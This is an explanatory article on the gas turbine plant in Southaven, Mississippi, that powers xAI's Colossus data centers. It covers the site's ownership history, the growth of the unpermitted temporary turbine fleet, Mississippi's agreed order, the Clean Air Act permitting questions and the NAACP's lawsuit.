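# The gas power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies xAI's data centers

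## The Southaven site, its owner and the data centers around it

The Stanton Road plant is a gas-fired power station at 2875 Stanton Road in Southaven, Mississippi, a city in DeSoto County on the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee. It supplies electricity to data centers that train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI. Since August 2025, trailer-mounted turbines running without air permits have generated the power. The company is building a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same land to replace them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and made it part of a business named SpaceXAI, so records from that year use both names for the same operation.

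### Either side of the state line

The oldest of the data centers, Colossus 1, is at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road in southwest Memphis, beside the historically Black community of Boxtown. xAI announced it in June 2024 and at first powered it with 35 gas turbines that had no permits, according to the *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), in which the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, set out its case over Southaven. By the end of summer 2025, Colossus 1 ran on permitted turbines and on power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region.

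Colossus 2 is on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a Memphis neighborhood that reaches down to the Mississippi border. xAI bought the property in March 2025. The Stanton Road plant lies about a mile to the south, by the measure in the Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025); other local reporting makes it a mile and a half. The third data center, MACROHARDRR, occupies a converted building at 2400 Stateline Road, on the Mississippi side, and adjoins Colossus 2, as Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) reported. (The NAACP calls it Colossus III.)

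The first two data centers are in Tennessee, and the third is in Mississippi with the power plant. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the plant burns gas in Mississippi and sends electricity into Tennessee. Mississippi therefore decides whether to grant the air permits, although the plant's first customer was in another state.

### From Duke Energy to MZX Tech

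The Stanton Road site had a power station long before xAI came. Duke Energy, a utility group based in North Carolina, owned the Southaven Energy Facility as one of its eight gas-fired "merchant" plants in the Southeast, which sold their output on the wholesale market. According to Electricity Forum's *Duke Energy to sell Southeast U.S. power plants*, the plant had a capacity of 640 megawatts and began commercial operation in the first half of 2002.

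In May 2004 Duke agreed to sell all eight plants, including Southaven, for $475 million to KGen Partners, which belonged to a private-equity fund, according to a notice from Willkie (2004), a law firm that represented the buyers. The FTC, the federal competition regulator, listed Duke Energy Southaven, LLC among the companies sold. The price covered about 5,300 megawatts of capacity, of which Southaven was roughly an eighth, though some later coverage, including a report by the Mississippi radio network SuperTalk, gave the full $475 million as the price of Southaven alone.

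Permit records are the main source on the later owners. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) register entry for the address, *MZX Tech LLC*, lists KGen Southaven as permit holder from October 2004, BTEC Southaven from autumn 2006 and AP Holdings Southaven from November 2008. On November 10, 2010, MDEQ revoked the station's Title V permit, the operating license that the Clean Air Act requires for a major pollution source. The site had been without one for almost fifteen years when xAI arrived. SuperTalk reported that no power operations remained there, though some of the old infrastructure did.

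xAI bought the land through MZX Tech LLC, a Wyoming-based affiliate. Bakken (2025), in *xAI buys Southaven property*, found the sale in the county's records that same week, in the middle of July 2025: 114.49 acres, from a property investment company named Stanton Road Peak Properties, with an easement dated July 16 that lets MZX Tech build transmission lines. SuperTalk gave the seller as Julie M. James, who may simply have signed for the company.

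The deed lists a placeholder price of ten dollars, which the first reports took at face value. Mississippi does not make property sale prices public, as SuperTalk explained when it corrected its story. CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025) put the real price at $10 million, which can't be checked against the deed.

MZX Tech and xAI shared managers. The NAACP addressed its letter to Brent Mayo as manager of MZX Tech, at xAI's Palo Alto address. Mayo was also the executive who spoke for xAI in Memphis. Michael Liberatore, then xAI's chief financial officer, represented MZX Tech in the easement papers. The land and the permits are in MZX Tech's name, while the public statements come from xAI, SpaceX or Musk.

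Mayo told a Memphis television station that the purchase would keep xAI "at the forefront of AI innovation" and bring jobs, but xAI did not publicly release any plans. It gave the state more detail. According to the NAACP, xAI met MDEQ that summer to discuss a 1.2-gigawatt plant on the site, and on July 25 Mayo wrote to the agency that portable turbines would run there until the permit was granted.

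On August 1, Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, announced that xAI would reuse the "long-vacant" Duke site. *Musselwhite comments on xAI expanding operations to Southaven* (2025), in DeSoto County News, describes the turbines as backup generators, but the temporary turbines were there to run Colossus 2 until the permanent plant was ready. A year later, in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), the state and MZX Tech called the 41 permanent turbines "the permanent power source" for the company's computing.

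### The $20 billion announcement

The first turbines arrived in Southaven five months before Mississippi announced the $20 billion project in January 2026, and they were brought in for a data center in Tennessee. The inventory attached to the *Agreed Order* lists August 1, 2025, the day of the mayor's announcement, as the arrival date of the first three temporary turbines, and the NAACP dates the start of installation and operation from the same day. Thermal photographs from October 31 show at least nine turbines running. MZX Tech did not buy the MACROHARDRR building until December 23, according to property records cited in Our Tupelo's *Is Elon Musk's xAI adding another data center in DeSoto County*. By then, a residents' petition against xAI's operations had more than 700 signatures.

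Governor Tate Reeves made the announcement on January 8. The Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) put the investment at more than $20 billion and promised "hundreds of permanent jobs throughout DeSoto County." In the release, Reeves called the investment the largest economic development project in the state's history, and Musk praised the "insane execution speed" of the company and the state. xAI expected to start operations in the building in February. The release described the power plant only as a nearby "newly acquired power plant site" and did not mention the turbines already on it.

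The release lists two kinds of tax relief. One is Mississippi's standard data center incentive, which needs no special act of the legislature. Lin (2026) sets out the terms in *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?* Qualifying companies receive a ten-year exemption from sales and use taxes on certain construction materials and equipment, plus exemptions from income and franchise taxes. To qualify, a company must invest at least $20 million and create at least 20 full-time jobs that pay 125 percent of the average state wage, or about $62,000 a year. xAI's stated investment is a thousand times the minimum. The legislature lowered these thresholds in 2019, when a typical data center was much smaller.

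The other kind is local. Southaven and DeSoto County agreed to "fee-in-lieu" arrangements, under which a company makes a negotiated payment in place of property tax. The payment can be as little as a third of the tax otherwise due, and the reduction can last up to ten years for each piece of property. The governor's office gave no terms for xAI's agreements or estimate of the lost revenue. Lin found that Madison County, where Amazon has its data centers, is the only county in Mississippi that publishes the payments it expects. The local cost of xAI's deal is therefore hard to judge from outside.

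The tax relief may not have brought the project to Mississippi. The Mississippi Development Authority, which runs the state program, argues that the state would never have collected this money had the companies gone elsewhere. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at the research group Good Jobs First, told Lin that officials often subsidize projects that would happen anyway. xAI's project seems to fit her description, because before the announcement the company already owned a power plant site a short drive away and a data center next door, and few other buildings would have been so close to both. This evidence is circumstantial, and talks with the state may have begun well before the purchase.

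The jobs figure also looks high. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the wider development was expected to create 100 jobs across six data centers.

### Why the company generates its own power

Power plants and data centers are both measured in megawatts (MW), the rate at which they produce or use electricity. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. A megawatt-hour is the amount of electricity that one megawatt delivers in an hour, so a 13 MW turbine running at full output for a day produces 312 megawatt-hours. The governor's office wrote that MACROHARDRR would raise xAI's "computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts." That figure is the electricity the computers need, and it is a poor guide by itself to how fast they calculate.

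A generator's nameplate capacity is the output its maker rates it for, and actual output is often lower. The smaller turbines at Stanton Road have a nameplate capacity of 16.48 MW each, but the inventory in the *Agreed Order* lists an expected local output of 13 MW at 59 °F. Hot air is less dense, so output would tend to fall further in a Mississippi summer. For most of the larger turbines, expected output equals nameplate capacity, so the total expected output of all 69 temporary turbines in the inventory is roughly 1,702 MW, only about 4 percent below their total nameplate capacity of roughly 1,776 MW.

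The turbines are simple-cycle. Each one compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding gas to spin a generator, then releases the exhaust through a stack with much of its heat unused. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam and drive a second turbine, which produces 50 percent more power from the same fuel, according to TVA's *Southaven*. That page describes TVA's own combined-cycle plant in Southaven, which has about 810 MW of summer capacity. It is a separate station that supplies the public grid, though at least one report of xAI's purchase used a photograph of it.

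xAI accepted the less efficient design for the sake of speed. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, Gaffney reports, so it brought in portable turbines. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, said in May 2025 that it had discussed grid options of up to 1.1 gigawatts for Colossus 2, but it had no final request from xAI in hand. Two months later xAI owned the plant site. It has gone on looking for equipment that it can install quickly: Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*, reported in November 2026 that the company had installed eight refurbished jet engines to avoid years of grid delays.

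The money an AI data center can earn explains the hurry. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates it at $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, the permanent plant's 1,200 MW would be worth at least $12 billion a year, and each month of delay would cost at least $1 billion. The estimate is for the industry and doesn't come from xAI's accounts, but even a fraction of it would be far more than the cost of burning extra gas.

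Engineers call this kind of supply "behind the meter," meaning that the customer generates power for its own use without passing it through the public grid. The company does not have to wait for a utility to build new lines and power stations, but it is still subject to the rules on air pollution. Most of the events since August 2025 concern how those rules apply.

### Timeline

- First half of 2002: Duke Energy's 640 MW Southaven plant began commercial operation.
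- May 4, 2004: Duke announced the sale of eight plants, Southaven among them, to KGen.
- November 10, 2010: MDEQ revoked the old plant's operating permit.
- June 2024: xAI announced Colossus 1 in Memphis.
- March 2025: xAI bought the Tulane Road property for Colossus 2.
- Mid-July 2025: MZX Tech bought the Stanton Road site.
- July 29, 2025: MDEQ agreed that portable turbines could run there for up to twelve months without air permits.
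- August 1, 2025: The first three temporary turbines arrived.
- December 23, 2025: MZX Tech bought the MACROHARDRR building.
- January 8, 2026: Governor Reeves announced the $20 billion data center.
- January 16, 2026: MDEQ opened public comment on a draft permit for the permanent plant.
- February 2026: SpaceX acquired xAI.
- February 13, 2026: The NAACP gave notice that it would sue over the temporary turbines.
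- March 11, 2026: The state Permit Board issued the construction permit for 41 turbines, after the unanimous vote described in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.
- April 2026: The NAACP filed its suit.
- June 2026: SpaceX raised $75 billion in its stock market debut, and days later the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side.
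- July 15, 2026: The last temporary turbines arrived, which brought the count to 69.
- July 30, 2026: MDEQ and MZX Tech concluded the agreed order, with a retirement date for every temporary turbine.
- August 31, 2026: Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reported the first shutdowns.
- September 1, 2026: Southaven approved the design of another data center, opposite the plant, on land from a swap described by Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*.
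- October 2026: A federal judge refused the government's request to dismiss the NAACP suit, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).
- October 28, 2026: Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues*, reported that the state was seeking penalties for data center construction without permits.
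- October 30, 2026: The court released its ruling against the company's own motion to dismiss, a date given in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).
- End of October 2026: Musk said that two more data centers, Gun Range and Spam, would start up by the end of November and in December.
- December 31, 2026: Deadline in the agreed order for shutting down the 14 smaller turbines; the dates for the newest of the others run to July 2027.

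## The temporary turbines, from August 2025 to their removal

The agreed order contains the fullest record of the temporary fleet. In its inventory, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality lists the type, capacity, arrival date and retirement date of each of the 69 units, using figures supplied by MZX Tech. The total of 69 is higher than almost every number made public in the spring and summer of 2026.

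### The machines

Fourteen of the 69 turbines are SMT-130s, made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. The SMT-130 is the mobile version of the company's Titan 130 industrial gas turbine. Another 34 are TM2500s from GE Vernova, formerly the power business of General Electric, and the other 21 are FT8s from Mitsubishi. The TM2500 and the FT8 are "aeroderivative" turbines, adapted from aircraft engines. The FT8 is based on the Pratt & Whitney JT8D, which powered early Boeing 737s.

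A TM2500 travels on two trailers, which carry the turbine, generator, air filter, exhaust silencer, switchgear and control house. GE says in a brochure, which the NAACP attached to its February 2026 letter, that a unit can be working about 11 days after the first trailer is parked and can reach full power within ten minutes of starting. The mobile FT8 also comes on two trailers. All the turbines at Stanton Road had to stay on their trailers to keep MDEQ's exemption from air permits.

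GE markets the TM2500 as a bridge to permanent power stations, and xAI used it that way. Few customers have used as many at once as MZX Tech, which had 34 at one site. The main example in GE's brochure is Egypt, where GE undertook to install 20 units, totaling 500 MW, in the six months before the summer of 2015.

| Type | Units | Nameplate capacity each (MW) | Total nameplate (MW) | Total expected output (MW) |
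|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 | 14 | 16.48 | 231 | 182 |
| TM2500 | 34 | 20 to 30 | 915 | 890 |
| FT8 | 21 | 30 | 630 | 630 |
| All | 69 | | 1,776 | 1,702 |

At its peak, the temporary fleet had far more generating capacity than the 1,200 MW plant that is due to replace it, even after some loss to summer heat.

Many of the turbines seem to be older models. GE's 2025 factsheet rates one version of the TM2500 at 36.9 MW at the US grid frequency, while those in the inventory are rated at 20 to 30 MW and labeled "Gen 4" to "Gen 8". The NAACP believes GE no longer sells the sixth and seventh generations.

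The company probably reclassified one turbine, an M35, as an eighth-generation TM2500. In September 2025 its consultant told MDEQ about the M35, a 35 MW unit that comes on four trailers. The NAACP's letter lists the M35 and three eighth-generation TM2500s among the first 27 turbines. The inventory lists four eighth-generation TM2500s and no M35 among the same 27, and every other type matches. Both models are built around the same GE turbine.

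Only some of the turbines on the site were running when images were taken, so the capacity figures are an upper limit on the fleet's output. Thermal images from October 31, 2025 show nine of the 18 turbines then on the site running, five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. A Floodlight investigation republished by ABC 17 News found 15 of 27 running in early 2026. Each set of images shows a single moment, and a cool turbine may have been a spare or just off for the day.

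### How the fleet grew, and what the public heard

MDEQ knew little about the fleet at first. Mayo's July 2025 message did not give the number, model or capacity of the portable turbines, according to the NAACP, whose lawyers obtained the correspondence through public records requests. Trinity Consultants, which dealt with MDEQ for the company, later supplied the details. On August 18, Trinity reported that three SMT-130s were in place and that 16 turbines were planned. The planned total rose to 17 by September 6 and to 18 a few days later, when the last turbine had reportedly not yet arrived. However, the inventory and a later email from Trinity both list all 18 as on the site by August 29.

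The company's capacity figures also changed. Trinity first reported a total of 400.5 MW for the 18 turbines, then lowered it to 354 MW in November. The first figure is close to their nameplate capacity in the inventory (405 MW) and the second to their expected output (364 MW), so the drop probably reflects a different way of measuring the same turbines' capacity.

Nine more turbines, seven SMT-130s and two TM2500s, arrived between November 30 and January 6. Trinity told MDEQ about them on December 11, when six were already there. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that xAI put the fleet at 27 in January, which was correct. But the NAACP complained in mid-February that neither the company nor MDEQ had made any public statement about the turbines, so the January figure can't have been widely known.

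The number of temporary turbines then stayed at 27 for eleven weeks. The Permit Board approved the permanent plant on March 11, and more temporary turbines began to arrive on March 24. The company brought in 42 between then and mid-July, so most of the temporary fleet arrived after the state had approved its replacement.

The NAACP's lawyers were soon using outdated turbine counts. Their April lawsuit was about 27 turbines, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. When they later asked for an injunction, they alleged that xAI had added six more by April 14, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* reported. That made 33, but the inventory lists 37 on that date.

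In early May MDEQ gave a much higher figure. According to emails that the Memphis Flyer described, Jaricus Whitlock, the head of MDEQ's air division, had asked Trinity about 19 new turbines, and Trinity replied with a "current inventory" of 46. Taft (2026), in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* for WIRED, used the same emails to calculate that xAI had added more than 500 MW since mid-March.

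The count of 46 turbines was already out of date when MDEQ spoke to the press on May 6. The inventory shows 51 turbines on May 2 and 54 on May 6. Units 1 to 47, excluding unit 46, which arrived in June, add up to 46 turbines. The newest 19 of these have a combined nameplate capacity of 535 MW, which fits Taft's figure. The inventory lists five more TM2500s arriving on May 2 and another three turbines within the next four days, so Trinity's list was probably just a few days old.

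MDEQ didn't require xAI to report new turbines. According to *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* (Rozier, 2026), the agency said xAI had notified it of the 19 additions "this week," about six weeks after the first of them arrived. xAI added another 15 turbines after the agency said it was "evaluating the situation" and would tell the company when it could bring no more.

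In a June 12 filing, the NAACP put the fleet at 57 turbines by mid-May, with two more planned, according to a repost of a news report, *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*. The inventory lists 58 by May 9 and 60 after two more arrived in June. On July 14 Reuters reported 59, again from correspondence between regulators and the company's representatives. Stanciuc called this roughly double what xAI had publicly acknowledged, which was true of the January figure of 27. The Reuters count was too low, because nine FT8s arrived between July 9 and July 15, and the inventory lists 67 turbines on July 14.

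| Date | On site, by the inventory | Expected output (MW) | Figure given for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 364 | 18, from aerial photographs |
| December 18, 2025 | 26 | 492 | 27, in Trinity's plan |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 505 | 27, from xAI |
| April 14, 2026 | 37 | 805 | 33, in the NAACP's motion |
| May 6, 2026 | 54 | 1,275 | 46, from MDEQ |
| Mid-May 2026 | 58 | 1,387 | 57, in the NAACP's June filing |
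| July 14, 2026 | 67 | 1,642 | 59, from Reuters |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | 1,702 | 69, in the agreed order |

The table shows that people outside MDEQ learned of the growth late, usually through a records request, and that the state sometimes learned of it late too. It doesn't show that the company hid turbines from the state, since the higher press figures come from emails by the company's own consultant.

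### The agreed order

When MDEQ and MZX Tech concluded the agreed order, the first three turbines were about to reach their twelve-month limit. The company wanted to keep 13 of the 14 SMT-130s for longer because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines. According to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agenda* (2026) for its August meeting, the company needed the extra time "to avoid a power shut down at its data centers." Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that MDEQ declined to comment beyond the order's text when Mississippi Today asked why it had agreed.

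All 13 may run until December 31, 2026, which gives three of them an extra five months and four a little over four months. The other six arrived in late November and early December 2025, so they gain three to five weeks. The fourteenth arrived in January 2026 and will be shut off before its year is up. Together the 13 have an expected output of 169 MW, about a tenth of the fleet's. If losing them would have shut down data centers, the company had very little power to spare, but this is hard to check because neither the order nor the agenda includes figures for the data centers' demand.

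In return, MZX Tech agreed to bring no more temporary turbines to the site after July 15, 2026, to keep each unit's listed emission controls running, and to report to MDEQ every two weeks which turbines it has shut down. Within 60 days, by late September, it had to begin testing the exhaust of the 14 SMT-130s for carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and volatile organic compounds, with results due 30 days after each test. From the day after testing, it must also monitor their temperature and pressure continuously. The testing requirement does not cover the other 55 turbines, which account for almost nine-tenths of the expected output.

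The ban on new turbines is probably the order's most important term. MDEQ counts twelve months separately for each turbine, so without a cutoff the company could have replaced each retired turbine with a new one and kept the fleet running indefinitely. But the ban came late. The last two FT8s arrived on July 15, the cutoff date, and the parties completed the order two weeks later.

If MZX Tech breaks a condition for a particular turbine, that turbine loses its status as a "mobile source" and needs a permit like any fixed one. The order imposes no fine because both parties to it agree that running the turbines without permits broke no Mississippi rule. The NAACP disputes this in court. Most of the other companies among the 42 orders on the August agenda agreed to pay penalties, some for offenses as small as a missed test on a fuel tank.

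The order requires all 14 SMT 130 turbines to stop by December 31, but one loosely drafted sentence, read alone, could let 13 of them run longer. It withholds permission to run any turbine past its deadline, "with the exception of 13 of the 14 SMT 130's." The exception most likely refers to the original twelve months.

In its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), SpaceXAI presented the order as a commitment to remove the turbines. It welcomed a "fixed removal timeline" and said it was "rapidly removing" them as permanent power came online. It also promised to invest in emission controls for all its mobile turbines and in equipment to reduce the noise.

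The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which along with Earthjustice represents the NAACP, called the order "a stark reversal" of the company's promise to run its turbines for one year, the Memphis Flyer reported. SELC also objected that the parties had negotiated in secret, without nearby residents. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's enforcement director, called MDEQ "complicit in xAI's lawlessness."

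The charge of a reversal is only partly right. MDEQ's letter of July 2025 already applied the twelve-month limit to each turbine separately, but the order lets 13 of the 69 run longer. The distinction may not matter much to people in Southaven, who were told that the turbines were temporary. The site will have had them for almost two years when the last one stops. The record also gives some support to the complaint about secrecy. MDEQ's executive director, Chris Wells, signed the order for the commission, and it went on the agenda four weeks later, in a batch for staff to add to the minutes.

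### Shutting the turbines down

| Deadlines | Turbines due off | Left afterwards | Nameplate capacity left (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 TM2500s | 58 | 1,486 |
| December 17, 2026 | 2 TM2500s | 56 | 1,431 |
| December 31, 2026 | 14 SMT-130s | 42 | 1,200 |
| March 23–26, 2027 | 3 TM2500s, 4 FT8s | 35 | 990 |
| April 2–30, 2027 | 7 TM2500s, 4 FT8s | 24 | 695 |
| May 1–8, 2027 | 9 TM2500s, 4 FT8s | 11 | 315 |
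| June 8–9, 2027 | 2 TM2500s | 9 | 270 |
| July 8–14, 2027 | 9 FT8s | 0 | 0 |

The order requires every TM2500 and FT8 to stop operating on the day before the anniversary of its arrival, as MDEQ had asked a year earlier. Compared with a strict twelve months for each turbine, the order retires one turbine five days earlier, the SMT-130 that arrived in January 2026, and 13 turbines later. The company gave up the freedom to add turbines, and the retirement dates, which were previously based on a letter, are now terms of a signed order.

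The schedule doesn't depend on the progress of the permanent plant, although SpaceXAI's statement links the two. The order doesn't require the company to shut down the temporary turbines ahead of schedule if the permanent ones are ready early. If the permanent ones are late, the company must either run its data centers on less power or ask MDEQ for another extension, as it did in July.

The shutdown deadlines are also unevenly spaced. None fall between the end of August and December 17, and the 42 remaining turbines can all keep running from New Year until March 23. Their combined capacity of 1,200 MW equals that of the whole permanent plant. The biggest drop comes in spring 2027, when 31 turbines must stop in less than seven weeks.

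By its own account, SpaceXAI met the first deadlines. On August 31, it announced that it had powered down 11 of the 69 turbines (Corder, 2026), the number due by August 28. The 11 due were all TM2500s from the first month, with an expected output of 273 MW, or 16 percent of the total. The remaining 58 had more than two and a half times the nameplate capacity of the fleet in January.

*SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) described the same event as a removal. The order only requires turbines to "cease operations" by their retirement dates and sets no deadline for removing them, though SpaceXAI has said they will all be gone by July 2027. Someone counting trailers from the air could therefore find more turbines than are allowed to run.

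## Whether the temporary turbines needed air permits

In the agreed order of July 2026, MDEQ and MZX Tech treated each trailer-mounted turbine at Stanton Road as a "mobile source" that needs no air permit. The agency had accepted that view a year earlier, four days after xAI put it forward. A federal judge rejected the view in October 2026 in the NAACP's lawsuit. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, and the remaining turbines can still run.

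### MDEQ's letter of July 29, 2025

Brent Mayo of xAI emailed MDEQ on July 25, 2025. According to the NAACP, he accepted that the company needed permits before it built "the permanent emission units comprising the facility," but said it would bring in temporary turbines first, which it considered "allowed." xAI had reason to expect an objection, because on June 17 the NAACP had given notice that it would sue over the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis.

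The head of the agency's air division replied the following Tuesday. Whitlock (2025), in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, agreed that the turbines were exempt under Rule 2.13.D of the state's air permit regulations for as long as they met two conditions. Each turbine had to be "mobile," meaning that it stayed fixed to a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and "temporary," meaning that the company intended to keep it on the site for less than twelve months.

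Whitlock set no limit on the number of turbines, their size or their emissions. The exemption could therefore expand from three turbines to 69 without a new decision by the state. Whitlock "implored" the company to keep down NOx and fine particles because of the existing air quality in DeSoto County, and asked it to report any extra emission controls, but the exemption did not depend on either request. A permit for a major source would have included binding emission limits, and the public could have commented on it before it was issued.

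The letter cites one state rule and no federal law. That omission became the main weakness in the company's position, because the NAACP's case is largely about how the state exemption fits into the federal Clean Air Act.

### Stationary sources and nonroad engines

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air quality standards, and each state writes a State Implementation Plan (SIP) to meet them. The plan must be at least as strict as the federal rules. Once EPA approves it, the federal government and private citizens can enforce it in federal court, as the NAACP explains in an injunction brief that Earthjustice published. EPA has approved Mississippi's plan, which adopts the federal PSD permit rules. MDEQ administers the plan, but a company that satisfies MDEQ can still violate federal law.

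A company needs a PSD permit before it builds a "major emitting facility." For the Stanton Road turbines, the NAACP uses the threshold of 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant. The threshold applies to the facility's potential to emit, which is roughly what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year, so a company can't avoid the requirement by leaving some turbines idle. The NAACP alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit several times the threshold in NOx alone.

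The permit requirement applies only to stationary sources, and the Act's definition of a stationary source excludes emissions from "a nonroad engine." Nonroad engines include those in tractors, bulldozers and many portable generators. Permitting them one site at a time would be awkward, so federal law mostly controls their emissions through standards that manufacturers must meet.

EPA's definition of a nonroad engine includes engines that are "portable or transportable," and wheels or a trailer count as evidence of this. Two of the definition's exclusions matter at Stanton Road. An engine is not nonroad if it stays at one location for more than twelve months, or if it is already subject to a federal performance standard, which is an emission limit that EPA sets for a type of new industrial equipment.

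MDEQ's two conditions closely follow the part of this definition about trailers and twelve months. They leave out the exclusion for equipment under a performance standard, on which the NAACP relies. Its argument runs as follows:

1. EPA has a performance standard for stationary combustion turbines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. That is about 3 MW of fuel energy. The smallest turbines at Stanton Road each produce about 13 MW of electricity, so all of them are well above the limit.
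2. In this standard, a turbine is stationary unless it propels itself or is meant to be moved while it works. The definition adds: "It may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability."
3. The trailer-mounted turbines therefore fall under the performance standard, which means they can't be nonroad engines.
4. Since they are not nonroad engines, they are stationary sources, and a group of them with enough potential emissions needs a PSD permit before construction.

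If this is right, xAI needed a permit before it installed the first turbines in August 2025, no matter how long they would stay on site.

The third step is probably the weakest. The statute defines a nonroad engine as one not used in a motor vehicle "or" not subject to a performance standard. A literal reading of "or" could include an engine that meets only the first test, but it would make the second test nearly pointless. EPA's regulation more clearly excludes engines regulated by a federal performance standard.

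The agreed order let seven of the SMT-130s keep running after they passed twelve months on the site in August 2026. A state can extend its own exemption, but it can't extend the twelve-month limit in EPA's definition of a nonroad engine. So even if a turbine could start out as a nonroad engine, those seven would have stopped being nonroad engines in August. EPA's definition also combines an engine's time on the site with that of any replacement that does the same job, which MDEQ does not do.

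### EPA's turbine rule of January 2026

In January 2026, EPA issued new performance standards for combustion turbines, with a separate category for temporary ones. A turbine in this category can stay at a site for up to 24 months under lighter emission requirements, but EPA still classes it as a stationary turbine. MDEQ, by contrast, considers a short stay a reason not to require a permit.

Earthjustice describes the rule more strongly, as a ruling that "such turbines require permits before they can run." But the rule is a performance standard, which limits emissions. The duty to get a construction permit comes from the PSD program and depends on how much a facility could emit. A site with 27 large turbines would probably need a permit anyway. Earthjustice also published thermal footage that Floodlight took of turbines operating at Stanton Road almost two weeks after the rule.

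The rule helped the NAACP, but the NAACP's case did not depend on it. The sentence about turbines mounted on vehicles comes from EPA's earlier 2006 standard and was in force when Whitlock wrote his letter.

MDEQ has defended the exemption by distinguishing "mobile" from "temporary" equipment. According to DeSoto County News, the agency told Mississippi Today in 2025 that temporary equipment, by which it then meant anything used for less than a year, falls outside the federal rules on mobile turbines. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at SELC, replied: "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits." MDEQ's distinction is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which has a category for temporary turbines and applies federal requirements to them.

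### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter in federal court, which is called a citizen suit. For most violations, they must first give 60 days' notice so that the government has time to act. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026 to xAI, MZX Tech, SpaceX, MDEQ, EPA and Governor Reeves. Neither the state nor EPA took enforcement action. On April 14, the sixtieth day, the NAACP and its Mississippi conference filed suit in the Northern District of Mississippi (case 3:26-cv-74).

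The defendants are X.AI Corp. and MZX Tech. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) covers the 27 turbines that it says the two companies installed between August and December 2025. It makes three kinds of claim:

- **State permits:** The companies built and ran a major source without the permits that Mississippi's federally approved plan requires.
- **PSD:** They had no PSD permit, so no regulator ever decided what the best available control technology (BACT) for the turbines was.
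- **Hazardous pollutants:** They built a major source of formaldehyde without the separate approval that federal law requires, and failed to follow the emission, monitoring and reporting rules for such turbines.

The NAACP wants the court to declare that the companies broke the law, to stop the turbines until they have permits, and to order pollution controls. It also asks for civil penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. At one violation a day from August 1, 2025, the maximum would have been about $57 million by the end of October 2026. The maximum would be higher if the court counted several violations a day, but a judge may set a much lower penalty.

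An order to stop running the turbines would matter more to the company than the penalties. At Cleanview's rate for data center earnings, one month without the turbines could cost many times the maximum penalty for a single violation over the whole period. Almost all of any penalty would go to the US Treasury, because the Clean Air Act lets a court direct no more than $100,000 to projects that benefit public health or the environment.

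To sue, the NAACP also has to show that the pollution harms some of its members. It says it has over 140 members in DeSoto County and more than 2,500 in the Tennessee county that includes Memphis, and it describes four of them without naming them. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines. She can hear them indoors, especially at night, and wears earplugs to sleep. A married couple about five and a half miles away use their garden less and invite relatives over less often. They have talked about leaving the house, which has been in the family for more than 20 years. The fourth, a retired man who lives about five miles away and spends most of his time outdoors, fears that the pollution will worsen his health problems.

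The four describe exposure, worry and changes in how they live, but none says that a doctor has traced an illness to the turbines. Their accounts may well be enough for the NAACP to sue. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court let people sue over pollution in a river because reasonable fears had led them to stop using it. To win at trial, the NAACP would have to support these accounts with evidence.

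On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. Judge Debra M. Brown set a hearing for August 24. In July the NAACP argued that xAI had not seriously disputed the amount of pollution or the lack of a permit, according to MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

### The company's defense

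xAI moved in June to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny summarizes its three arguments: the turbines are mobile and need no permit, the NAACP has no right to sue under the Clean Air Act, and suits of this kind are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law.

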